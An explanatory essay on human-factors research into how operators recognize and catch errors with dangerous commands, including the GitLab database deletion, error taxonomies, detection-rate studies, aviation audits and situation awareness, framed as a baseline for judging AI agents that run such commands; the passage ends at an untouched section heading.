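# How human operators recognize dangerous commands, and how AI agents compare

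## Dangerous commands and the vocabulary of human error

A high-consequence action is a command that would cause large or hard-to-undo harm if it were wrong. Examples include deleting a live database, sending a very large sell order, and giving a patient ten times the intended dose. System administrators, traders and clinicians issue commands like these as part of their ordinary work. Since the 1940s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people perform with machines and procedures, have collected evidence on how operators notice or miss the danger. AI agents, which are language models that work toward a goal by issuing commands through software tools, now run many of the same commands, and that evidence is a standard to compare them with.

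On Linux and similar systems, the command `rm -rf data` deletes the folder named "data" and everything inside it. The "r" extends the deletion to every subfolder, and the "f" suppresses the confirmation questions. The deleted files don't go to a recycle bin. An engineer may type this command several times a day to clear out a test folder, but the same command can wipe out a company's data if it is run on the server that holds the customers' records.

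On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, ran a deletion meant for the standby database on the primary one. The standby had stopped copying from the primary, and the engineer wanted to empty the standby's data directory so that copying could start afresh. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), around 300 GB had been deleted by the time the engineer stopped the process. A shorter notice that GitLab (2017) published the day after the deletion reports that about 4.5 GB remained.

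An operator can prevent harm from such a command before or after running it. To recognize the danger, the engineer would have had to check the machine's name before pressing Enter, but saw no reason to because emptying the standby is safe. The engineer did fairly well at error detection, which means noticing an error after it has happened, and stopped the deletion within moments. (The two accounts differ on whether "a second or two" passed before or after the engineer noticed.) Stopping the deletion hardly helped, because a computer deletes files much faster than a person can react.

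GitLab then had to recover the data, but its daily backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and the mail server had rejected the emails that would have warned someone. The company relied instead on a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Restoring the service took some 18 hours, and the company estimated that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The psychologist James Reason made the general case for working on detection and recovery in *The detection of errors* (1990), arguing that people in high-risk work need better ways to limit the effects of errors because nobody can guarantee to eliminate them.

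### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Psychologists often sort errors by what the person intended. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as the performance of an action other than the intended one. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) sorts errors first by whether the person meant to act at all, and if so, by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did but failed to reach the goal, the error is usually a mistake.

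A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly, such as typing an amount into the wrong field. A lapse is forgetting a step or a condition, so that a needed action never happens. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows from an intention or plan that was wrong for the situation. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's antibiotic has made a mistake.

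A violation is a deliberate departure from a known rule, usually without intent to harm. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008) gives the example of British Rail, which forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were too short to fasten except at the moment the wagons met, so shunters stood there anyway, and a number of them died each year in the years before 1994. Reason comments that breaking the rule need not hurt anybody, and that the deaths result from an error someone makes while breaking it.

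One of the slips Norman describes, the mode error, matters a great deal at a command line. It is an action that would be right in one system state or environment but is done in another. The name comes from early text editors, which treated the same keystrokes as text in one mode and as commands in another. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Norman says mode errors arise when the intention is formed, but he still classes them as slips. They could reasonably be classed as mistakes, since the person types what they mean to type and is wrong only about the situation.

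The GitLab deletion was a mode error made while carrying out a mistaken plan. The copying tool was waiting silently for the primary to start sending, as it normally does, but the engineer suspected that leftover files on the standby were blocking it. The colleague who knew how the tool behaved was not around that night. Wiping the standby, as intended, would not have fixed the problem, but it would have done no damage because the engineers had already emptied that machine.

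### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants, classified the same material differently, by how the person controls the action. In Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), skill-based performance proceeds smoothly and without conscious control once the person has formed an intention. The person usually cannot explain afterwards what information guided it. In rule-based performance, the person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, perhaps learned from experience or a manual, such as clearing the cache when the disk is full. In knowledge-based performance, no rule fits, so the person has to set an explicit goal and work out a plan from a mental model of how the system behaves.

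Rasmussen also noticed that operators can use the same reading in different ways. Someone following a rule treats a gauge as a sign to act, and only someone reasoning about the mechanism treats it as evidence of what the system is doing. Switching from one use to the other is hard. Rasmussen quotes an operator from Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. The operator told Congress that the designers had built the indicators for the emergencies they anticipated, and that in other situations the readings could lead operators to wrong conclusions.

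Reason's *Performance levels and error types* (1990) combines the two schemes by placing slips and lapses at the skill-based level and dividing mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. Violations can occur at all three levels, from habitual corner-cutting to improvisation in an emergency.

Suppose now that an engineer has to free some disk space, and that the folder "data" disappears from the live server. It could have happened in any of these ways:

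- The engineer has two windows open, one on the test server and one on the live server, and types the command into the wrong one. This is a slip, and more exactly a mode error.
- The folder was due for deletion, but only after the engineer had copied it elsewhere. A phone call interrupts the work, the engineer comes back believing the copy is done, and deletes the only version. This is a lapse.
- The engineer deletes the folder on purpose, taking it for a stale copy. This is a mistake. It is rule-based if the engineer relied on a rule such as "folders untouched for a year are safe to remove", and knowledge-based if the system was unfamiliar and the engineer reasoned to the wrong conclusion.
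- Company rules require a colleague's approval for any deletion on the live server. It is two in the morning and the engineer goes ahead alone. This is a violation, although for it to do damage the engineer must also be wrong about the folder.

The server's log would contain the same line in every case, so an investigator has to find out what the engineer meant and believed to tell the cases apart. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, a guide from the Irish workplace-safety regulator (HSA), recommends checklists, cross-checks and fewer interruptions to prevent slips and lapses. It recommends drills and diagnostic aids for mistakes, and removing people's reasons for cutting corners for violations. If a prompt asks "Delete data?", the engineer in the wrong window will answer yes, because that engineer does want to delete data. Adding the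 server's name to the question might prevent that error, but presumably wouldn't help the engineer who knows which server it is and has misjudged the folder.

### How an agent issues a command

An agent needs a harness, the program that runs its commands. The harness sends the language model a block of text containing the user's request, any standing instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a shell for running commands. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as running `rm -rf data` in the shell. The call doesn't affect any files unless the harness runs it. The harness checks the call against its permission settings, then runs it, blocks it, or shows the user an approval prompt and waits. After the command runs, the harness adds any output or error message to the block of text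 and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply or something stops it.

Recognition can therefore happen in the text that the model generates before the call, or at the approval prompt, where the user sees the command. Detection comes later than it does for a person, at least in the simplest version of this loop, because the model receives nothing while the command is running. It could not stop a deletion partway, as GitLab's engineer could, and would have only the result to work from.

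### What a human baseline has to measure

Anyone who wants to know whether agents handle such commands better or worse than people needs a human baseline. That takes a count of errors per opportunity, where an opportunity is any occasion on which someone has a high-consequence action to carry out, whether or not it goes well. It also takes the share of those errors that somebody detects in time, and the harm that the rest do. Write *p* for the error rate, *d* for the share detected in time and *h* for the average harm of an error that gets through. The expected harm per opportunity is then

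$$p \times (1 - d) \times h$$

The error rate alone is a poor guide, as a hypothetical example shows. If people err once in 1,000 deletions and catch 90% of their errors in time, they miss one error per 10,000 deletions. An agent that errs half as often but catches only half its errors misses one per 4,000 deletions, which is two and a half times as many. All three quantities also vary with the type of error, so a careful baseline would calculate them for each type and add up the results.

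Incident reports are the most plentiful record of human error, but they cannot supply the numbers this formula needs. They don't count the opportunities for error, since nobody reports a deletion that went fine, and they miss the errors that people catch. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) classified pilots' reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System and found mostly lapses and mistakes, with relatively few slips. Alexander attributes this to pilots correcting their slips before anything worth reporting happens.

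Errors that nobody notices also go unreported. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. Scaled up to a year, that came to about 51,000 errors, against 36 reports on file, a ratio of about 1,400 to one. The estimate rests on a limited period of observation and counts doses given half an hour off schedule as errors, so the exact ratio does not deserve much weight. But even if the reports missed only 49 of every 50 errors, they would be useless as a count.

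Accident files are also limited to errors that happened to get past a system's defences. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, points out that very few unsafe acts cause any damage in a well-protected system, because several defences have to fail together. If GitLab's backups had worked, the engineer's error would still have caused trouble that night, but people outside the company might never have heard of it.

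Specialists publish estimates of how likely people are to err at given tasks. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of some 60 years of research on human error, reports doubts about the accuracy of these estimates, and advice to use the methods behind them to identify possible errors but not to estimate probabilities. A useful baseline has to come from observation or experiments that count both the opportunities for error and the errors made, including those that had no consequences.

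### The hindsight objection

Several prominent researchers think the term "human error" reverses cause and effect. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, begin with the astronomer Maskelyne, who in 1796 fired an assistant whose observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the discrepancy. *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) contrasts two views of error. The "old view" treats human error as the cause of accidents and tries to protect systems from unreliable people, while the "new view" treats it as a symptom of failure. On the new view, "human error" is a judgment people make after they know the outcome. By then the warning signs look obvious, and Read and colleagues note that people assign more blame when the outcome is worse.

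Good evidence supports the objection. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated B-17 bomber landing crashes. Pilots were retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, and the two had identical switches next to each other. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge shape to the other. Read and colleagues report that these "pilot errors" virtually disappeared after this and similar work on cockpits. Reason cites an analysis of 180 events at nuclear plants that found 387 root causes. At least 92% of the causes were man-made, but the operators had initiated only about 8%. In its own inquiry, GitLab similarly kept asking why until it arrived at a backup procedure that nobody had tested because nobody was responsible for it.

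Still, the categories predict which errors get caught, which the critics' account leaves out. Norman argues that detecting an error requires feedback and a discrepancy between what the person expected and what happened. A slip tends to produce that discrepancy, because its result differs from what the person wanted. A mistake produces the result the person intended, so nothing looks wrong until the consequences arrive, and a lapse often produces no event to notice. People should therefore catch their own slips and need help with the rest. Alexander's pilots fit that pattern, since most of the lapses and mistakes they reported had required an air traffic controller to step in. This evidence is partly circular, because Alexander infers that pilots catch slips from how seldom they report them, but laboratory studies that record errors directly support the same pattern.

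The objection does change how the categories should be assigned. Whoever classifies an error has to go by what the operator intended and knew at the time, and preferably has not yet seen the damage. The category also explains only part of an accident. Calling the GitLab deletion a mode error suggests that a more conspicuous machine name in the command prompt would help, and GitLab put that change on its list of repairs. But the category doesn't explain why the backup store was empty, which accounts for much of the harm.

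## How often people catch their own errors, and how

As Norman argued, people can detect an error only if they get feedback that differs from what they expected. According to Alexander, they also need some monitoring that compares the feedback with the expectation. If the feedback, the expectation or the monitoring is missing, people don't notice the error, however large it is.

In one of Alexander's cases, an air traffic controller cleared an airliner to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain understood but accidentally entered 3,000 in the altitude window. A second glance would have exposed the slip, because the captain expected to see 8,000. If the captain had instead misheard the instruction as 3,000, the window would have shown the expected number, and looking again would not have helped. The controller could still have caught the error, knowing the real instruction and seeing on radar where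 the aircraft was going.

People may overlook a discrepancy if most of the evidence fits their explanation. In 1981 the researcher Van Eekhout put 36 marine engineers through simulated breakdowns in a supertanker's engine control room and recorded 86 errors. Alexander takes the results as a sign that operators settle for an explanation that partly fits and don't look for evidence against it.

The nurses in Barker's hospital study noticed none of their medication errors, including one nurse who made eight. They had little to check their work against. The hospital recorded doses with the help of medication cards, and nobody rechecked the cards against the physicians' original orders. Of the errors, 37% were omissions, which leave nothing to see, and another 18% were drugs that nobody had ordered for that patient. If a patient got worse, the change could be mistaken for the illness itself or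 a reaction to the medicine.

### Four routes to detection

Psychologists have classified the ways people come to notice an error, mostly by asking them to think aloud while they work. Bove (2002), in *Development and Validation of a Human Error Management Taxonomy*, reviews several of these schemes. They differ in detail, but four routes cover most of the cases:

- Sudden realization. The person becomes aware of a specific error, often without looking for it. Skilled typists frequently know that they have hit the wrong key before they see the letter on the screen.
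- Suspicion. Something looks odd, but the person doesn't yet know what is wrong. A first officer in Alexander's sample began to doubt a position report that the crew had already sent, looked into it, and found a problem with the clock setting.
- Routine check. The person looks things over with no particular suspicion. A captain making a regular cross-check of the flight computer saw that the aircraft was not going to meet an altitude restriction.
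- Refusal by the system. The equipment will not carry out the action. Another first officer tried twice to enter a restriction into the flight computer, which rejected it both times, and then realized that the computer was in the wrong mode for that entry.

This kind of refusal is a hard block, a limit that the operator cannot override. It is the only one of the four that does not depend on the operator's expectations, because the barrier is in the equipment. But it stops only what its designer thought to forbid. A command to delete a folder is valid even on the wrong server, so an ordinary system would not refuse it.

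The routes also differ in timing. A sudden realization can come before the action is complete, whereas suspicion usually follows a strange result. A routine check happens whenever the person has scheduled it, and some experts deliberately schedule it before the action. For *Error Management Training*, Thomas and Petrilli (2004) interviewed 14 experienced airline instructors about how they handle errors. One instructor shuts down a small auxiliary engine as part of a drill after starting the main engines. This instructor had formed the habit of stopping whenever a hand went to that switch and asking whether the auxiliary engine should be on or off. Thomas and Petrilli call this pre-action attention. It briefly makes an automatic movement deliberate again, while there is still time to change it.

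### Detection rates in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can count the errors that participants miss because they know the right answer. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), people working on two statistics problems detected only 25 of their 56 errors. They most often noticed an error because a calculation had given an extreme value. Instructions to check each step eliminated nine errors.

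In *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, Allwood (1984) studied 16 people who thought aloud while working on two statistics problems. According to Alexander, they detected 69% of their errors overall, including 87% of their execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which correspond to mistakes.

The difference came almost entirely from sudden realization, through which people caught 64% of the execution errors and 23% of the method errors. Suspicion at an odd result caught similar shares of both, 22% and 26%, and routine checks caught only 2% and 5%. Alexander also puts execution errors at 62% of the mix and method errors at 21%. If those are shares of all the errors made, the overall detection rate of 69% implies that people caught only about a quarter of the rest, which were mainly skipped steps and higher-level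 mathematical errors. That would fit with Allwood's results, which also suggest that people have trouble detecting their own omissions.

In 1987 Rizzo and colleagues gave 16 people a database to search, again thinking aloud, under two conditions. In one, the complexity of the task varied over four sessions, but people used the same operations throughout, so that these could become automatic. In the other, participants looked for a different item in each session, though always within the same record. They made 1,277 errors in all and detected 1,097 of them, or 86%. Alexander reproduces the breakdown:

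| Condition and type of error | Sudden realization | Routine check | Suspicion | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying complexity: slips and lapses | 72% | 7% | 4% | 16% |
| Varying complexity: rule-based mistakes | 42% | 9% | 35% | 14% |
| Varying complexity: knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 10% | 57% | 18% |
| Same record: slips and lapses | 82% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Same record: rule-based mistakes | 82% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
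| Same record: knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 2% | 37% | 32% |

(The figures for slips and lapses in the same-record condition add up to only 96%, so the 5% may be a little low.)

In the same-record condition, participants failed to detect 32% of their knowledge-based mistakes and 5% of their slips and lapses, which fits the usual claim that people catch slips more readily than mistakes. When complexity varied, the gap almost disappeared, with 18% of mistakes and 16% of slips and lapses undetected. Rizzo and colleagues attributed the missed slips to the demands of planning. People who are working out what to do have little attention left for how they are doing it, so they are more likely to slip and less likely to notice. An engineer improvising a repair at night faces much the same demands.

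The link between the type of error and how people detected it was more consistent than the detection rates. In both conditions, people mostly caught slips through sudden realization and knowledge-based mistakes by becoming suspicious of a result. Bove reports the same association in a later study of process control in a steelworks. So even where people detect mistakes about as often as slips, they probably detect the mistakes later.

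These figures don't give a separate detection rate for lapses, because Rizzo and colleagues counted them together with slips. Alexander makes the same complaint about a much-quoted average from Reason, who combined several of these studies and concluded that people detect 86.1% of their skill-based errors. Skill-based errors include both slips and lapses, so a high detection rate for slips could easily hide a low one for lapses.

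In a 1990 diary study of errors outside the laboratory, Sellen asked 75 people to write down every error they made during the day and how they had noticed it. The diaries can show how people noticed their errors, but they cannot yield a detection rate because they omit errors nobody noticed. According to Alexander's summary, people noticed 39.5% of the errors from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. Another person pointed out 15.6%, and a physical or technical limit stopped 7.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people discover them through a different process, being reminded. Excluding lapses, people noticed a little over half of the errors only from their outcomes.

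### Why incident reports give a different picture

Alexander also used the pilots' incident reports to find out who had detected each error. Of the 1,091 reports that met the selection criteria, 245 described a specific error and how it was detected, and 224 of those made clear who had detected it. Air traffic controllers caught 52.7% of these errors, the person who made the error 24%, the other pilot 18.8%, and ground staff such as dispatchers 4.5%.

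Selection probably explains why airline pilots caught only 24% of their reported errors while people searching a database for an experiment caught 86% of theirs. Pilots have no reason to report an error that they correct at once. A captain has good reason to file a report when the aircraft has already left its assigned altitude and a controller has seen it, because the reporting system offers to waive penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Alexander therefore warns against reading the figures as proof that controllers are the most efficient detectors.

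Laboratory participants were good at catching slips, but the pilots in the file had caught only 6 of the 43 slips whose detector Alexander could identify (14%), compared with 26% for lapses and 19% for mistakes. The differences between the three rates are not statistically significant, but selection into the file would produce a low rate for slips.

Studying only critical incidents can give a very distorted picture of how people err and recover. Bove classified errors from recordings of trainee air traffic controllers in a simulator and compared them with critical incidents that experienced controllers had described in interviews. Decision errors made up 18% of the errors in the simulator and 61% in the incidents. Errors in carrying out an action or speaking an instruction made up 22% in the simulator and 8% in the incidents. In the simulator, 87% of errors had no consequences or ended in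 recovery, compared with 32% in the incidents. The comparison is imperfect because trainees and experienced controllers presumably make different errors anyway. Still, someone who knew only the incidents would conclude that controllers rarely misspeak and that most errors end badly, and neither was true in the simulator.

### Watching normal flights

One way to avoid selection bias is to have an observer record errors during the flight. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on a scheduled flight and records their errors, whether they respond, and what happens next. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues, describes the precautions that persuade pilots to fly as they normally would. Observers do not record names, flight numbers or dates, a crew may refuse to be observed, and the airline and the pilots' association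 sign an agreement that nobody will use the data for discipline. A panel from the airline then reviews the records and removes entries that were not errors under the company's procedures.

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarizes an archive of observations of normal flights. About 80% of the flights had at least one observable error, and the average was about three errors per flight. Crews missed or did not respond to about 45% of the errors. Thomas and Petrilli, citing other observations of normal flights, report that up to half of errors go undetected.

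The 45% includes both errors that the crew missed and errors that they saw and left alone, so it is an upper limit on the share of recorded errors that went unnoticed. LOSA counts deliberate shortcuts as errors, and a pilot who has skipped a checklist on purpose is unlikely to respond to having skipped it. Experts also knowingly tolerate some errors. Bove describes a simulation resembling air traffic control in which people let more harmless errors stand as their expertise grew. The recorded errors also leave out those that observers can't see, such as a wrong belief that hasn't yet affected what the pilot does with the controls. Some pilots may also be more careful than usual with a stranger watching.

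Most of the unanswered errors could not have mattered much. Merritt and Klinect report that about 25% of all errors were mismanaged, meaning that they led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. Even if all of those had gone unanswered, at least 20% of all errors had no response and no bad consequence. Whether an error was mismanaged depended heavily on its type. Procedural errors, such as an omitted callout, were about half of all errors but less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones, while errors in handling the aircraft were a third of all errors and three-quarters of the mismanaged ones.

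Pilots also have time to correct some errors that they miss at first. Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) describes a captain who meant to hold the aircraft at 22,000 feet but pressed the button twice, which switched the altitude hold on and then off again. Neither pilot noticed the slip, but the captain saw the aircraft leave its altitude, flew back and engaged the hold properly. The crew could recover because the change in altitude was visible and reversible.

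### Adding a second layer

Reason pointed out that an error in a well-protected system has to get past several layers of defence to do harm. For an airliner, Alexander lists these layers as the pilot who made the error, the other pilot, crews of other aircraft, and finally controllers and other staff on the ground.

A second check helps even if it catches only half of the errors that reach it. Suppose that operators make 1,000 errors and detect them at the overall rate of Rizzo's participants, who missed 180 of 1,277. About 141 errors would remain. If a second person reviewed the work and caught half of those, about 70 would get through, so the two checks together would stop 93% of the errors.

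The weak point is the phrase "half of what is left". The probability that an error gets past both people is

$$P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

The example replaces the last term with the second person's average miss rate. That is correct only if the two people's misses are independent, meaning that the second person is no more likely to miss an error the first missed than any other error. But the 141 remaining errors include a disproportionate number that are hard for anyone to see.

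As a hypothetical example, suppose 800 of the 1,000 errors are conspicuous and 200 are obscure. The operator catches 780 of the conspicuous errors and 79 of the obscure ones, leaving 20 and 121, or 141 as before. The second person catches 60% of conspicuous errors and 10% of obscure ones, which would average 50% on the original 1,000. But they catch only about 24 of the 141 errors that reach them, so 117 get through instead of the 70 expected from that average. Neither person's average catch rate would reveal the problem.

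Dependence between two checkers can also help, when the second is well placed to see what the first cannot. Bove describes an experiment in which pilots watched a film of a routine flight and tried to spot the crew's errors. They caught rather few, but most of those were mistakes, which people seldom notice in themselves. They caught hardly any slips, presumably because they didn't know what the crew had intended. A second checker like that could stop more of the errors the first one misses than its overall detection rate suggests. Judging how far two checkers depend on each other takes evidence from real double checks, and some of the best comes from hospitals.

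Incident reports can't settle how often people catch their own errors. Alexander's sample, for example, contained only errors that somebody had detected, so the fact that controllers and ground staff detected all 128 errors that had got past both pilots doesn't show that they catch every such error.

Noticing another person's error is also not enough to stop it. Bove cites a scheme by Sasou and Reason in which a colleague has to detect the error, point it out, and get it corrected, and any of these steps can fail. In 1972 the crew of an airliner over the Florida Everglades were so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice they had accidentally switched off the autopilot. A controller saw on the radar that the aircraft was descending and asked how things were going out there. The pilots thought the question was about the light and answered that they were fine. The aircraft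 crashed moments later. In a British case from Bove's material, a controller told a Boeing 767 to maintain 31,000 feet when it was flying at 28,000, and it climbed towards another aircraft. A colleague noticed and spoke up, but the controller replied that the 767 wasn't on the frequency. Two people had to speak up several times between them before the controller called the aircraft and turned it away.

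### Why these rates don't transfer to irreversible commands

In these studies, people caught anywhere from none of their errors, among Barker's nurses, to 86%, in the database experiment. The rate depends on the feedback the task gives, the mix of errors, and whether anyone had to notice them within a certain time. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* likewise treats the situation as at least as important as the person's psychology in triggering an error. None of these rates describes people in general, and there are further reasons not to apply them to a rare command that cannot be undone.

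The most serious problem is timing. Experimenters count any error that the participant notices before the end of the task. For an irreversible deletion, *d*, the share detected in time, should include only errors noticed before the data is gone. In Rizzo's data, when complexity varied, participants detected 82% of their knowledge-based mistakes, including 57% of all such mistakes that they caught because something seemed odd. If the odd thing had been an empty disk, those catches would have come too late, and the useful detection rate would have been at most 25%. It would probably have been lower, because sudden realizations and routine checks often come after the action too.

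Rizzo's participants also became better at detecting errors with practice, as they learned to use the feedback and to specify what they intended. Typists can feel a wrong keystroke because typing is so familiar, but an administrator who deletes a live database once a year doesn't have that familiarity. Rarity might help, though, if people slow down for a command they know is dangerous, like the instructor who stops at the switch. They would first have to recognize the danger, which GitLab's engineer did not.

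Researchers would also struggle to collect enough cases to measure the rate directly. If 100 administrators each issued one such command a week, and one command in 1,000 were wrong, they would make about five errors a year, and observing 100 errors would take about 19 years. Simulated tasks could produce enough cases much sooner, provided that the task gives the same feedback as the real command and the researchers record whether each person noticed the error before or after pressing Enter.

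## Situation awareness: knowing what one is acting on

To notice the danger before pressing Enter, an operator has to know what the command will act on. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. Hers is the usual definition, though others exist. All six primary studies in *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, a recent review, used it.

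Suppose an administrator is about to restart a server called app-3 because it has become slow. At level 1, perception, the administrator notices that this window controls app-3, the server is slow, and a colleague is logged in to it. At level 2, comprehension, the administrator works out what those facts mean. App-3 took over the payment service when another machine failed last night, and the colleague is halfway through copying files from it. At level 3, projection, the administrator anticipates that the restart will stop payments for about four minutes and interrupt the copy. The server may not come back, because someone changed its start-up settings in March and nobody has restarted it since.

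A higher level can fail even when the lower ones are sound. The administrator may read the name correctly but not know that app-3 now handles payments, or may know that but not think of the start-up settings.

Endsley also listed how each level can fail, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applied the list to hospital incidents. Perception fails when a fact is unavailable or hard to make out, or when the person doesn't look, misreads it or forgets it. In one case, an anesthesiologist took over a patient near the end of an operation and hung a new infusion bag, not knowing that the tubing was full of concentrated adrenaline. The new fluid pushed the adrenaline into the patient, whose blood pressure shot up to 250. An administrator who takes over a half-finished migration can be similarly unaware of the state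 it was left in.

Comprehension fails when the person has no mental model of the system, has the wrong one, or relies too much on what is normally true. For example, a nurse changing a syringe of ketamine prepared the strength usually used for sedation, which was 50 times the strength this patient needed for pain treatment. Projection can fail because the person assumes a current trend will continue.

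### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's method for measuring awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While the operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. For the restart, the questions might be which machine the window controls, which services depend on it, and how long they would be down. A big advantage of SAGAT is that the experimenter collects the answers before anyone knows how the task will end.

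In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997), 20 air traffic controllers watched re-created errors and reported on two occasions what they were aware of. The controllers were only watching, and people probably keep better track of traffic they are directing themselves.

SAGAT tests what people remember, which isn't quite what they need to know. An administrator who never memorizes the machine's name, but always reads it before a restart, would fail the question and still be safe. Another might remember the name perfectly and then type into the wrong window. The questions can also change what people pay attention to, since someone who has had to name the machine at one freeze will probably keep checking it until the next. This is a serious problem for measuring how often operators check in ordinary work.

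A freeze also interrupts the task, and the pause might make the operator reconsider. Endsley looked for such an effect in simulated air combat and found no sign that the freezes changed how well pilots performed, but a pause might still make an administrator reconsider a command.

The experimenter also has to decide in advance which facts matter. *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015) quotes the researchers Sarter and Woods, who objected that it is futile to look for the most important contents of awareness because the significance of any fact depends on the context. For example, App-3's start-up settings are irrelevant to nearly everything an administrator does with the server, so a general list of questions would probably leave them out, but they could determine whether this restart is a disaster.

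### Which level fails most often

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, took errors from pilots' reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Alexander also used, and sorted them by level of situation awareness. About three-quarters were errors of perception. Schulz and colleagues did the same for 200 consecutive reports to a German anesthesia database and found a situation awareness error in 163 of them. The table gives each level's share of these errors in the two studies.

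| Level | Jones and Endsley, aviation | Schulz and colleagues, anesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76.3% | 46.6% |
| Comprehension | 20.3% | 38.7% |
| Projection | 3.4% | 14.7% |

If most errors begin in perception, then most operators would have understood the danger had the relevant fact reached them. Displaying that fact is necessary but often not enough. Jones and Endsley's largest category, at about 35% of all the errors, was information that the pilots had available and did not attend to. A machine's name in the corner of a terminal window is that sort of information, and many people will not read it.

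Perception errors dominate partly because of how Schulz and colleagues coded the cases. When one failure led to another, they counted only the most basic one. If a doctor doesn't attach a monitor and therefore doesn't realize that the patient is short of oxygen, that counts only as a perception error. The two raters also agreed on the level of error in only 66.9% of cases, a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It seems safe to conclude that perception errors are common and that projection errors are rarer in reports, but I would not rely on the exact shares. Projection errors may look rare because people seldom write down what they had expected to happen.

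Neither the writer's experience nor whether the case was an emergency made a detectable difference to how often these errors appeared.

### Mode errors and look-alike environments

A mode error like the one at GitLab may also have caused an air crash. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain. Pilots used the same knob to set the autopilot's descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. One explanation that French investigators considered likely was that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast as they intended. The main difference on the display was that it showed "-33" instead of "-3.3".

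Similar systems cause mode errors because an operator who confuses them sees no sign of the mistake. Engineers make a test server resemble the live one on purpose, since a test on a very different machine would prove little. The two accept the same commands and have the same folders, often with similar files. An engineer who thinks a live server's window controls the test server will therefore see nothing unexpected. Administrators have caused outages this way, and coding agents have also mistaken live systems for test systems.

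Habit makes the problem worse. Suppose an engineer works on the test server 19 times out of 20. If they assume they are on it without looking, they will usually be right, and each success makes checking seem less necessary. But they will be wrong every time they are on the live server, where a mistake can do real harm.

Hospitals have look-alikes too. In one of Schulz's reports, someone used a starch solution instead of saline to keep an arterial line open because the two looked similar. In another, staff had mixed up two anesthetic drugs between their pumps, and the displays showed the drug names in small type. Besides the B-17's identical switches, pilots had trouble with cockpit displays. Woods and Cook describe early research by the psychologist Paul Fitts and a colleague, who found that the design of the displays led pilots to misread instruments relatively often, especially when they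 were busy.

A distinctive name isn't enough, because a system can change state without the operator doing anything. If the primary database fails, software may automatically promote the standby, db-2, to primary. An administrator may then read the name "db-2" correctly but still think the machine is the standby. A label showing the machine's role would help, provided it updates when the role changes.

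### Carrying on with the plan

Sometimes an operator understands the situation at the start but sticks to the original plan even after new cues count against it. Researchers call this tendency *plan continuation*. In June 1999 an American Airlines crew approaching Little Rock, Arkansas, hoped to land before a thunderstorm reached the airport. Controllers reported worsening wind and visibility, but the crew continued the approach. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and the captain and ten passengers died.

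Part of the explanation is that the reasons for a plan tend to be clear at the outset, whereas the reasons against it often emerge one at a time, and each may seem too weak to justify stopping. Work also tends to get busier towards the end, which leaves less attention for reconsidering. Suppose the administrator has to restart five servers before four in the morning. The second takes longer than usual to come back, and after the third a queue of unprocessed orders starts to grow. Neither sign proves that anything is wrong, and three of the five servers are already done. If the administrator had decided beforehand to stop once the queue passed a certain length, they would not have to judge at half past three whether it was too long.

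People can also keep a wrong belief even as they change their actions. In another of Schulz's cases, an anesthesiologist connected a syringe that was supposed to contain the painkiller remifentanil but held only saline. When the patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, the anesthesiologist deepened the anesthesia, but this didn't help. The mix-up was discovered when the nurse returned and asked whether anyone had added the drug.

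### Does the concept explain anything?

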